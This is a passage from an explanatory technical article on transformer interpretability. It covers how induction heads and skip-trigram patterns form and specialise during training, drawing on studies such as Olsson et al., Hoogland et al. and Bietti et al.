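The theorem also doesn't explain why the one-layer models in earlier experiments lacked induction heads. Those models had 12 heads (h), a width of 768 (m) and texts of up to 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits of precision (p), h × m × p is about 147,000, while the proof requires no more than about 1,000 for a text of that length. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer model of this size solving the task by an elaborate method.

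A better explanation of those experiments is that one-layer models lack the simple method. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

new keyⱼ = a × keyⱼ + (1 − a) × keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of a, between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now contain information about "Mr" without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed a large improvement in predicting later tokens in a text, which ordinary one-layer models never do. The extra layer therefore seems to matter mainly because it gives the keys access to the preceding token.

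### How well the simple circuit describes trained heads

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's researchers trained two-layer attention-only models and reliably found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. They then replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's usefulness remained. The measure amounts to

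share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with idealized attention) / (loss without the head − original loss)

For example, suppose a model's loss is 3.00 normally, 3.20 without the head and 3.07 with idealized attention. The idealized version then recovers 0.13 out of 0.20, or 65%. Redwood's results were:

| Head | Idealized attention | Share of the loss difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
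| previous-token head | always to the previous token | 99% |
| induction head | to the start token and to exact matches of one token | about 65% |
| induction head | the same, plus matches of two tokens in a row | about 75% |

The previous-token head does almost exactly what its name suggests, but the induction head is more complicated. Even when the longer matches are included, about a quarter of its effect on the loss remains unexplained. Some of this may come from looser matches, and some from skip trigrams stored in the same head, since one head can have several functions. Scherlis doesn't break it down further. Redwood also found separate skip-trigram heads in these models, so learning induction doesn't stop a model from using skip trigrams.

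A published correction to Elhage and colleagues' paper also suggests that real induction heads are more complicated than the minimal circuit. One of their figures showed how strongly each second-layer head used the output of each first-layer head. They meant to multiply the relevant weight matrices and take the product's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their software moved one of the matrices from one end of the product to the other to save time. This preserves the product's eigenvalues, apart from extra zeros, but can change its Frobenius norm.

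By accident, the incorrect calculation responded strongly to the composition that induction uses and filtered out other kinds. The original figure therefore showed only one first-layer head taking part in composition, the previous-token head. The corrected figure still shows that connection, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected only this figure, but correcting it narrows another of the paper's conclusions. Elhage and colleagues had described the heads that didn't take part in composition as roughly a larger collection of skip trigrams, and there are fewer such heads than they first thought.

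### Longer and partial matches

Matching only the current token often leaves several candidates for the next one. An article might contain both "New York" and "New Jersey", for example. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this problem with artificial sequences in which a token can have several successors. When the researchers removed all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. Induction heads can therefore contribute even when the current token alone doesn't determine the next one.

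One solution is to compare more of the preceding text. If several first-layer heads each copy a token from a different distance back, the induction head can match two or more tokens at once. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for matches of any fixed length.

Long exact matches are rare, however, which is the same problem that n-gram models have. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that an induction head can deal with this by also using partial matches. In their construction, the head compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position, and gives that position the weight

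exp(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + βₖmₖ)

Here m₁ is 1 if the tokens one place back agree and 0 if they don't, m₂ is defined the same way for the tokens two places back, and so on. The β values, which come from the model's weights, set how much each match counts. The probability of a token is its share of the total weight. If the β values are very large, only the best matches count, but with smaller values the head combines evidence from long and short matches.

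The matching tokens don't have to be next to each other. Goodman's skipping models used "Show Stan a good time" in the training data to predict "time" after "Show John a good". An induction head of this kind can do the same with a phrase from earlier in the current text. Suppose it compares four tokens and every β is 2. The position of "time" matches on "Show", "a" and "good", so its weight is e⁶, or about 403. If "idea" follows another "good" and nothing else matches, its weight is e², or about 7. If 100 other positions match nothing, each has a weight of 1, and "time" still gets 79% of the total. An exact match of all four tokens would have a weight of nearly 3,000.

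D'Angelo and colleagues also found that attention to the start token can add the same small amount to every token's count, so tokens that haven't yet appeared after the current words still get some probability. This is a classic smoothing method for n-gram models.

Transformers trained on artificial sequences developed the predicted attention patterns. In those sequences, the probabilities for the next token depended on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and each sequence had new probabilities that the model had to infer. The sequences are simpler than natural language, but the result fits Redwood's finding that two-token matches explain part of what one-token matches miss. It also shows that induction heads, like skip trigrams, can use patterns with gaps, though an induction head takes the pattern from the current text.

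### Matches in meaning

In larger models, some induction heads match and copy tokens that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues write this as A\*B\* … A → B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that helped to translate between English, French and German. As the model produced a translation, the head attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next, even where the word order differed.

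Another head matched lines by type in lists where each line named a month or a color, then an animal or a fruit, and ended with a number for that combination of categories. For example, "April frog" and "March snake" were both labeled 0, while "purple frog" was labeled 2. When the model predicted a label, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly across the four equally common types. Both heads also passed the test with repeated random tokens, so they could match identical tokens as well as different tokens of the same type.

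Induction and learned associations work together in these cases. To translate "seen" as "vu", the model has to find the right place in the English sentence, which depends on the current text, and must already have learned that the two words correspond.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models divide induction between two groups of heads. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy whole words, including words that the tokenizer has split. For example, if the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token induction head attends to "window" and a concept induction head attends to "ane", where the model has information about the complete word.

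The researchers identified concept heads by their effect on the token after next. If a head's output at the current position already makes the second piece of a word more likely, the head probably carries information about the whole word. They applied this method to four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found little overlap between the top heads of each type.

They then replaced the heads' outputs with averages while the models worked through lists of ten words. Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing token heads had the opposite effect. Either group alone was enough to copy ordinary English words. With 32 token heads removed, the model began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.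 OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b had less clear effects.

The "semantic induction heads" in Ren, Guo and colleagues' *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) are further from ordinary induction. When such a head attends to a word, it raises the logits of related words. In the paper's example, attending to "pen" makes "nice" more likely if the text has described the pen as nice, and "writing" more likely because pens are for writing.

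Ren and colleagues looked for these heads in InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads. In cases where a head gave one word more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other, they identified the earlier words that the head made more likely than average and calculated the related word's share of the total increase. For the relations between a verb and its subject or object, this share reached almost 0.3 in some heads. It stayed below 0.1 when they replaced the related word with an arbitrary one. They also tested seven relations between things, such as "part of" and "used for", and found between 5 and 15 relevant heads for each.

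Despite their name, these heads needn't do induction, because the measurement doesn't require the current word to have appeared before, or the head to attend to the word after its earlier occurrence. For example, a head that attends from "a" to "pen" and makes "nice" more likely follows the pattern *pen … a → nice*, which has the form of a skip trigram.

A head in a later layer that attends to "pen" may not be relying on a learned link between "pen" and "nice", because earlier layers may have added information about the surrounding words to "pen". Ren and colleagues' test of the seven relations provides some evidence for this, because they replaced the names of things with single capital letters. The model can't have learned in training that one arbitrary letter is part of another, so any real sensitivity to the relation must come from the text. However, a head that raised the probability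 of every capital letter in the sentence could also score fairly high.

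## When skip trigrams appear during training

A small transformer first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns stored in its weights, and then induction. Skip trigrams seem to appear in the middle of this sequence. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers who followed models through training measured patterns without gaps or compared whole models with each other.

### Stages in one training run

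*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed a two-layer attention-only model through 50,000 training steps. The model had about 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer, and it trained on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens, so the tokenizer split many ordinary words into several tokens.

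They divided the run into stages using the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. They estimated it throughout training and placed a boundary wherever it briefly stopped rising or falling.

They then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages:

| Steps | What the model learned | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
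| 0–900 | bigrams | how closely its predictions matched the frequencies of token pairs in the training text |
| 900–6,500 | common n-grams | its loss on the last token of common n-grams, compared with its loss on ordinary text |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads | attention to the preceding token in random sequences |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads | attention from a repeated token back to the place where it first occurred, in random sequences |

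They found no significant change in the remaining 33,000 steps.

The stages overlap more than the table suggests. Some first-layer heads began to attend to the previous token during the n-gram stage. The scores of the two main previous-token heads kept rising while the induction heads formed. The heads that later formed the induction circuit also began to read each other's output during the n-gram stage, before this had any measurable effect on attention or predictions.

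The boundaries also depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it has to be to count as a pause. With these settings fixed, five runs from different random starting points all went through the same four stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, which studies the same model, reports three more runs, some of which had no separate third stage.

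### What the n-gram score leaves out

The n-gram score doesn't test skip trigrams. To get a list of common n-grams, Hoogland and colleagues took the entries of GPT-2's full vocabulary and split them with their own 5,000-token tokenizer. For each length, they kept the first 1,000 entries that split into that many pieces. Most entries in GPT-2's vocabulary are words or parts of words, so the score largely measures whether the model can finish a word, such as "Linux" from "L" and "in". The score is

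n-gram score = (average loss at position n of ordinary text) / (average loss on the last token of the n-grams)

If the losses were 4.5 and 1.5, for example, the score would be 3. Dividing by the loss on the n-grams separates progress on these patterns from a general improvement in using context. The scores for three and four tokens rose sharply between steps 900 and 6,500.

These patterns have no gap, so the model needs to know which token is one or two places back. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by setting the position vectors to zero. This made almost no difference to the loss before step 900 but clearly raised it afterward. But a skip trigram works at any gap length and doesn't need positions, so this test can't show when skip trigrams appear either.

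The bigram score is the cross-entropy between the pair frequencies and the model's predictions, so its minimum is the entropy of the pair frequencies. The excess over this minimum measures how far the model's predictions are from those based on the current token alone. This excess was smallest around step 900, at 0.3 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), which means that the probability from the pair table was typically about e^0.3, or 1.35, times the model's probability.

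The average effect of skip trigrams at step 900 must have been fairly small, because the gap would have been bigger if they had already been changing many predictions by large factors. The model could still have stored some that rarely apply. After step 900, its predictions moved away from the pair frequencies, but we can't tell from the score how much of this came from skip trigrams and how much from contiguous n-grams.

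### Comparison with a one-layer model

A one-layer attention-only model can't form the usual induction circuit, so it shows what a model learns from pairs, skip trigrams and short contiguous patterns. Hoogland and colleagues trained one the same way as their two-layer model. In both models, the bigram score reached its best value at step 900, the position vectors began to matter, and the n-gram scores started to improve. But the one-layer model's learning coefficient had an additional pause at about step 400 and then fell until step 900, which the researchers did not closely investigate.

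*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* makes a more direct comparison. The researchers trained a zero-layer model and a one-layer model to serve as references, and measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from each of them over the course of training. For one position in a text, the distance from a reference model is

distance = Σ_C P_ref(C) × log(P_ref(C) / P_two-layer(C))

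The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero only if the two models make identical predictions. The two-layer model first behaved like the zero-layer model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, and then like the one-layer model. It began to diverge from the one-layer model around the third stage, when the previous-token heads formed.

This comparison is better evidence about skip trigrams than the n-gram score because it doesn't depend on a list of patterns. It includes everything the one-layer model has learned, with or without a gap, and gives more weight to patterns that affect more of the text. But it can't isolate skip trigrams, since a one-layer model also has heads that attend by position, and its tokens compete for attention. Two models can also make similar predictions using different patterns. According to the study, the model learns "multigrams" in the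 second stage. The term covers common contiguous n-grams and skip n-grams, but the study has a separate score only for the contiguous ones.

The researchers also found one skip trigram at step 8,500, just before the main increase in induction. The small tokenizer splits "than" into "th" and "an", and the pattern *more … th → an* helps to complete the word in a comparison. Removing a certain first-layer head at that step particularly hurt these predictions, so the model had learned this skip trigram by the end of the third stage and may have learned it much earlier.

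A model may learn some skip trigrams only after induction. A pattern such as *Israel … K → nes* is useful in few texts, so it could take much longer to learn than *more … th → an*. The same study found that some heads learned more complicated gapped patterns, such as matching nested brackets, after the third stage.

The boundary at step 900 may also be less clear in models with vocabularies of ordinary size. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their 5,000-token vocabulary made the pause there more prominent. With 50,000 tokens, each pair is rarer, so a model probably learns its pairs over a longer period and may still be learning many of them when it starts learning longer patterns.

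### The abrupt formation of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed over a short period in models of every size, except one-layer models, where they never formed. They usually formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models.

They also measured how much a model's predictions improve with more text, by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the change, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed near that value for the rest of training, even in models of very different sizes. The difference never became large in the one-layer model.

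Before the change, text beyond the first 50 or so preceding tokens hardly affected the loss on a token. A skip trigram can use a source token from any distance, but longer text may have helped little because it also brings more competition for attention and more false matches. Induction is more selective, so it can make better use of distant text.

The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the loss curve, which averages over all tokens. For small models, the curve also first departed from that of a one-layer model at this point, which agrees with the comparison of predictions in the 3-million-parameter model.

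The amount of training text before the change varied, however, so the order of learning seems more consistent than the timing. Hoogland and colleagues used 100 texts of 1,024 tokens at each step, so their induction stage ran from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. It ended before the change usually began in Olsson and colleagues' models.

The evidence is also less detailed for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each, so a change that looks sudden could have been somewhat gradual. They also considered that models may learn to combine layers at this point, which would produce both induction heads and other ways of using context. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of a longer text, so other mechanisms can't have contributed much there.

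"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes a modified architecture in which a head can mix the previous token's key into the current one. In models with two or more layers, this change made in-context learning improve earlier than usual. This suggests that the improvement comes later in ordinary models partly because they must first learn a previous-token head.

### Why a skip trigram takes longer than a pair

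A simple calculation suggests why training would find pairs first. Suppose a model has learned nothing yet, and the word after "keep … in" is "mind". The direct path can raise the logit of "mind" by changing one number, the entry for "in" and "mind". A head's contribution is instead the sum Σⱼ Aⱼoⱼ, where Aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and oⱼ is its OV entry for "mind". Training changes a weight faster if a small change in it has more effect. The two relevant effects for "keep" are:

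- effect of its OV entry on the logit: A_keep
- effect of its attention score on the logit: A_keep × (o_keep − Σⱼ Aⱼoⱼ)

An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so in a text of 100 tokens "keep" gets about 1%. Raising its OV entry by 1 then raises the logit of "mind" by only 0.01, compared with 1 for the same change on the direct path. Changing the attention score has no effect at all at this point, because the OV entries are all zero. Once the OV entry for "keep" is higher than the average, attending to "keep" becomes useful, and more attention makes the OV entry grow faster. (In a real model the entries start at small random values and share weights, so the steps are less distinct.)

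The pair "in the" also has the advantage of occurring far more often than "keep … in mind". Induction can help with any repeated text, so it applies very often, but it is slow to start because it needs a previous-token head in addition to the right attention and OV circuit in a later layer.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) observed much the same order within the induction circuit. They generated 256-character sequences in which most characters followed the pair frequencies of Shakespeare's writing. But in each sequence, a few "trigger" characters always had the same successor, chosen at random for that sequence. For example, "a" might always precede "b" in one sequence and "s" in the next. The model can store the ordinary pairs in its weights, but it has to find a trigger's successor in the sequence itself.

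Two-layer transformers predicted the successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and with 95% accuracy when they varied. Accuracy was measured only from a trigger's second appearance onward, when its successor was already known. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

To see how the circuit formed, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model so that each part of the task had its own weight matrix. The simplified model learned the ordinary pairs quickly and induction more slowly. They then froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. When they froze the second layer's output matrix, which belongs to the OV circuit, the attention matrices learned nothing useful. But the output matrix learned the right associations even when attention was still nearly uniform.

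The output matrix can start copying while the head still averages over all earlier characters. The correct successor of a repeated trigger has always appeared earlier in the sequence, while other characters are no more common than usual, so the average contains slightly more of the correct one. Once the output matrix copies, it becomes useful for the second-layer head to attend to the right place, which in turn makes it useful for the first-layer head to attend to the previous character. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in an idealized version of the model, three gradient steps in this order are enough to learn the whole circuit.

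The ordinary pairs in this task aren't skip trigrams, so the experiment shows only that one kind of stored pattern comes before induction. But the first step, learning to copy while attention is still spread nearly evenly, would work in a one-layer model too. This may help explain why Elhage and colleagues found so many copying heads in their one-layer models.

### Learning from counts in the current text

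*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used a task with no fixed letter patterns to memorize. Each training sequence came from a Markov chain over two or three letters, which chooses each letter according to probabilities that depend only on the letter before it. Every sequence had new, randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

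Suppose the sequence so far is ABABABBA. It contains four As and four Bs, so a prediction based only on how common each letter is gives both a probability of 50%. But B came next after all three earlier As. The best estimate adds one to each count to allow for chance:

P(B after A) = (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

The two-layer transformers went through three phases. They first gave every letter the same probability, then predicted from how often each letter had appeared, and then switched rather suddenly to predicting from how often each letter had followed the current one. A one-layer transformer never took this last step. When each letter depended on the two before it, the models passed through a similar series of solutions, each using one more letter of context.

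The letter-count solution amounts to a complete set of copying skip trigrams, all equally strong. In this task, a model therefore learns to copy very unselectively before it learns induction.

Real text differs because most of its skip trigrams, such as *keep … in → mind*, link particular tokens that the model has to remember from training. The result supports the view that models learn simpler ways of using context first, but it can't show when a language model would learn a given stored pattern. Two or three letters are also too few to reproduce the difference between common and rare tokens.

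*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) helps explain why training stays at these simpler solutions for so long. Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss. This gradient is an average of the model's errors, each weighted by how a change in the weights would affect that prediction, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose "keep" appears earlier in 10% of the texts that have reached "in", and "mind" comes next in 10% of those texts but in only 1% of the others. A model that looks only at "in" does best by giving "mind" its overall probability:

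0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

This is 8.1 percentage points too low when "keep" is present and 0.9 points too high when it isn't. Because these errors average to zero (0.1 × 8.1 = 0.9 × 0.9), the model can improve only through a change that depends on "keep", not one that affects all texts with "in" equally.

If a head still gives "keep" some attention, training can find such a change. If the head's attention is almost entirely on other tokens, A_keep is close to zero, and so are both effects calculated above. Varre and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified two-layer transformer that learns n-gram probabilities from the current sequence. Solutions that use too few of the preceding tokens are nearly stationary, meaning the gradient there is close to zero. It reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights.

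In a run where each token depended on the previous three, the loss plateaued at the levels expected from using none, one and two of them. Varre and colleagues also apply the argument to patterns with gaps, where, for example, a model uses the tokens one and three places back but not the one in between. These patterns are closer to Goodman's skipping models than to skip trigrams, because the gaps have a fixed length and the model estimates the probabilities from the current sequence.

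The theorem explains why training can slow down at a simple solution, but not why training reaches that solution first. A model trained on real text learns a very large number of patterns with different frequencies, so pauses for individual skip trigrams would happen at different times and mostly disappear in the average loss.

### Whether earlier patterns help or delay induction

Edelman and colleagues found that a simpler solution, predicting from letter counts, can delay induction. They changed the training sequences so that letter counts were no help in predicting the next letter. With two letters, for instance, they can do this by making A and B equally likely to repeat, so that both occur equally often in the long run. Transformers trained on these sequences learned induction much faster, without a long pause, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

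Their analysis of a smaller model suggests why. At the start of training, the gradient for the first layer mostly favors attending to the current letter, which suits the letter-count solution. It begins to favor the previous letter only after the second layer has partly learned its part of the task. If letter counts are useful, the model can settle into using them before this happens.

Other stored patterns may help induction heads form. A head that attends to the previous token helps a model predict contiguous three-token patterns, and it is also half of the induction circuit. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, attention to the previous token began to increase during the n-gram stage, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* found that the heads that became previous-token heads had earlier predicted simple n-grams. This timing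 suggests that learning n-grams helps, but a proper test would require removing common n-grams from the training text and checking whether induction heads formed later. A skip trigram with a variable gap would probably help less, because it gives the model no reason to attend to the previous token.

The training data also affects how general the mechanism is. When Bietti and colleagues used the same triggers in every sequence, the second-layer head responded only to those characters. It found their successors in the current sequence, but its weights stored which characters to look for. When the triggers varied, learning took longer, and the head came to respond to any repeated character. Learning was also slower when each sequence had fewer triggers, or when the triggers were always rare characters.

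Varying the successors had a similar benefit with little additional downside. A model trained on successors that followed ordinary pair frequencies was less accurate on test sequences with unusual successors. A model trained with successors chosen uniformly at random did well on sequences with either ordinary or unusual successors.

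## How heads specialise in gapped patterns

In the two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues followed through training, different heads come to specialise in different gapped patterns. One head in the second layer predicts closing brackets, another predicts "from" after "prevent", and a third predicts "than" in comparisons. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* identified these roles by removing each of the model's 16 heads in turn. It labels heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 1:4 is the fifth head in the second layer.

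### Sorting each head's most important predictions

To remove a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over the dataset. They did this on 100,000 samples of training text and collected the 1,000 predictions whose loss rose most. A program then compared each of these predictions with four categories, in this order, and stopped at the first that fitted:

1. Induction patterns, which repeat a sequence from earlier in the text.
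2. Bracket-like patterns, in which the next token closes something that an earlier token opened. These include brackets, quotation marks and split constructions such as "neither … nor" and "Why … ?".
3. Skip n-grams from a list that the researchers had drawn up.
4. Contiguous n-grams. The stretch of text from the token with the most attention to the predicted token had to occur in at least two of the collected predictions.

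The researchers call the second category Dyck patterns, after the formal languages of correctly nested brackets. They regard these as a special case of skip n-grams, because the gap between an opening and a closing bracket can have any length. The results for the heads with gapped patterns were:

| Head | Category | Share of the 1,000 predictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | bracket-like | 98% | brackets, quotation marks, asterisks in formatted text |
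| 1:3 | bracket-like | 43.2% | "neither … nor", "most … ever" |
| 1:3 | skip n-gram | 32.6% | full stops in abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A." |
| 1:4 | skip n-gram | 43.6% | "prevent … from", "keep … safe", "turn … into" |
| 1:1 | skip n-gram | 37.5% | *more … th → an* |
| 0:7 | bracket-like | 23.4% | brackets, including nested ones |
| 0:6 | skip n-gram | 5.7% | words that follow a closing quotation mark |
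| 0:2 | skip n-gram | 3.2% | words that follow a closing parenthesis |

Head 1:4 has the most varied set of gapped patterns. It also helps with "accused … of", "asked … whether" and "solve … problems", and it predicts the slash after a site's name in a web address, where the source token is "://".

Gapped patterns are concentrated in the second layer, even though one-layer models show that a first-layer head can store them. The main exception is head 0:7, in the first layer. The program matched less than a quarter of this head's predictions to brackets, but the researchers read the others and found many bracket-like cases that it had missed. Most of the rest seemed to involve skip n-grams.

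Several other heads mainly predict contiguous n-grams. Head 1:0, for instance, handles prices, the word "ago" and hyphenated phrases such as "first-ever". The researchers call these heads and the ones in the table multigram heads, eleven in total. The remaining five heads are two previous-token heads, two induction heads, and 0:5, which attends almost entirely to the current token.

### What the percentages leave out

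The researchers made the list of skip n-grams by hand and expect that it missed quite a few. The program probably counted some of the missing ones as contiguous n-grams. It would do this with a phrase like "violated these laws" if the phrase were not on the list but occurred twice among a head's 1,000 predictions. The shares for skip n-grams are therefore probably too low.

They also depend on the order in which the program checks the categories. It checks for brackets first, so "neither … nor" counts as bracket-like. A single word can fall into two categories. When "than" follows "more", predicting "th" is bracket-like and predicting "an" is a skip n-gram. The researchers consider both categories gapped, so it makes sense to add them, which gives head 1:3 a share of about 76%, the second highest in the table.

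The full stops in "N.A.S.A." are always one letter apart, so a head could predict them from a fixed distance. Counting them as skip n-grams may therefore overstate how closely head 1:3 fits the strict definition of a skip-trigram head.

The 1,000 predictions where the head matters most are at most 1% of those in the sample. They show what the head is best at, but it may do something else in the rest.

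Removing one head at a time can also miss functions that several heads share. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how the 16-layer Pythia-1B closes brackets. Removing all eight heads in its first layer did far more damage than the sum of the eight separate removals. In the small model, a pattern that two heads both store might not appear among either head's top 1,000 predictions.

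### Measuring how much a head stores

The researchers also estimated how much information each head contains, using a version of the local learning coefficient that varies only that head's weights. Consider all the settings of these weights that keep the loss within a small amount t of its trained value, while every other weight stays fixed. The coefficient measures how fast this region shrinks when t is halved:

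λ = −log₂(volume at t/2 ÷ volume at t), as t approaches zero

Suppose a head had only two weights, and changing them by u and v raised the loss by u² + v². The region where the loss rises by less than t is then a disc with area πt. Halving t halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss rose by (u + v)² instead, an example that Ji and colleagues use, changes that cancel out would not affect the loss. The region would be a strip with width proportional to √t, and λ would be ½. If neither weight affected the loss, λ would be 0. The coefficient λ is therefore higher when the training data constrains more of the head's weights.

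Nobody can calculate this volume for a real head. The researchers instead made many small random changes to the head's weights, favoring those that kept the loss low, and used

estimated λ = 30 × (average loss after the changes − original loss)

The factor of 30 is a setting of the method. They call the result the weight-refined learning coefficient.

In the second layer, the heads with the most distinct multigrams among their 1,000 predictions had the highest coefficients. The induction heads and the bracket head 1:5 had low coefficients. This makes sense if a head that follows one general rule needs less information than a head that stores many unrelated phrases.

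How the coefficients changed during training also separated some types of head. When the researchers sorted the second-layer heads into two groups by the shape of these curves, the induction heads formed one group. With four groups, the bracket-like heads 1:3 and 1:5 formed a pair. The remaining pairs were 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4, so the two heads with many ordinary skip n-grams were each grouped with a head that mainly stores contiguous n-grams. The coefficient can apparently distinguish heads that follow a rule from heads that store a list, but there's no sign that it can distinguish a list of gapped patterns from a list of contiguous ones.

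The data-refined version of the coefficients was calculated on computer code instead of general text. On code, the multigram heads scored lower and the induction heads scored higher, especially head 1:6. The two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on general text, but removing 1:6 hurt the model's predictions of repeated punctuation and syntax more than removing the other did.

Some of these results have a simpler explanation. If a head matters a lot to the model's predictions, random changes to its weights will raise the loss more, regardless of how much it stores. The final coefficients rank the heads in nearly the same order as another kind of ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text. Six multigram heads in one layer are also too few to separate the amount a head stores from its general importance.

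Ji and colleagues raise a further problem with the estimate. In Pythia-1B, the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the average loss described a much wider region than the definition calls for. They did not test the 3-million-parameter model, where the changes may have been small enough to avoid this. With a method that kept the changes small, the coefficients ranked Pythia-1B's components similarly to ablation on artificial bracket strings (rank correlation 0.64), but much less so on brackets in natural text (0.16).

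### Patterns that move between heads

A head's role can change considerably during training. When the researchers repeated the sorting with the model from step 8,500, the first-layer head that completed *more … th → an* was 0:7, which also completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, the predictions that 0:7 affected most involved brackets and no longer included those two words, and 1:1 completed "than" instead.

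Head 1:0 also took over the word "ago" from head 0:0. At step 8,500, 0:0 predicted it after phrases like "one year", and 1:0 seemed uninvolved. By the end of training, 1:0 predicted "ago" after these phrases, while 0:0 predicted it only as the end of a longer word, such as "Santiago" or "archipelago".

When a pattern drops out of a head's top 1,000, the head may not have lost it completely. Head 0:7, for example, might still help a little with "than" but much more with brackets.

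The researchers also looked for the same shift without using a list of patterns. They recalculated every head's coefficient, using their one-layer reference model's predictions in place of the real next tokens. A head now scores highly only if its weights help the two-layer model match a one-layer model's predictions, which include skip trigrams. During the third stage of training, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall while those in the second layer were still rising. The second-layer coefficients eventually fell too, but much less.

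The researchers concluded that the first-layer heads stop handling some simple patterns and start to support heads in later layers. The "than" and "ago" examples fit this conclusion well, though they are only two patterns.

### Why some patterns need two layers

Consider "keep her in the loop". The current token is "the", and "loop" should become more likely only if "keep" appeared earlier and "in" comes directly before "the". In a one-layer model, one head can attend to "keep" and another to the previous token, but their effects on the logit of "loop" simply add up. Let k be the effect of "keep", and let i and o be the effects of a preceding "in" and "on". The model needs something like this:

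| Text | Needed change in the logit of "loop" |
|---|---|
| keep … in the | k + i = 3 |
| keep … on the | k + o = 0 |
| in the, without "keep" | i = 0 |
| on the, without "keep" | o = 0 |

The last two rows make i and o zero, so k would have to be both 3 and 0. Competition for attention can sometimes resolve this conflict, as in the task with four strings, but a second layer does so more directly. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about "in" to the position of "the". A second-layer head can then compute its query from "in the" rather than "the" alone, and attend to "keep" only when the whole phrase fits.

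Nested brackets need more than this, because the right closing bracket depends on which opening brackets have already been closed. After "(see [3" the next closing bracket should be square, but after "(see [3] above", which has the same two opening brackets, it should be round.

One solution is to track depth, the number of open brackets. In "(see [3] above", the round bracket opens at depth one and the square bracket at depth two. By the word "above", the depth is back to one, so the next bracket to close is the latest one that opened at depth one. A first-layer head could estimate the current depth by spreading its attention over all the brackets so far, if opening and closing brackets had opposite effects on its output. A second-layer head could then attend to an opening bracket at that depth.

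The trained model's attention patterns are compatible with this. Head 1:5 mostly attends to the bracket that needs closing, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely. But the researchers did not work out which algorithm the heads use.

### Evidence for a multigram circuit

They did test whether 1:5 relies on the first-layer multigram heads, using a method called path patching on artificial sentences with parentheses. It has two steps:

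1. Run the model with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save the output of 1:5.
2. Run the model normally, but replace the output of 1:5 with the saved one.

In the second run, the first-layer heads can affect everything except 1:5, so any increase in loss must come from 1:5 losing the information it normally gets from them.

With nested parentheses, the loss rose, starting at about the time the first-layer heads were losing their simple patterns. With unnested parentheses, the procedure also hurt predictions during the induction stage, but the effect was small by the end of training. Removing head 1:5 itself raised the loss sharply. So this head closes unnested parentheses mostly without the first-layer multigram heads, but uses them for nested ones.

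The other evidence comes from K-composition, the kind of link that joins a previous-token head to an induction head. For each pair of heads, the researchers calculated

K-composition score = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ ÷ (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

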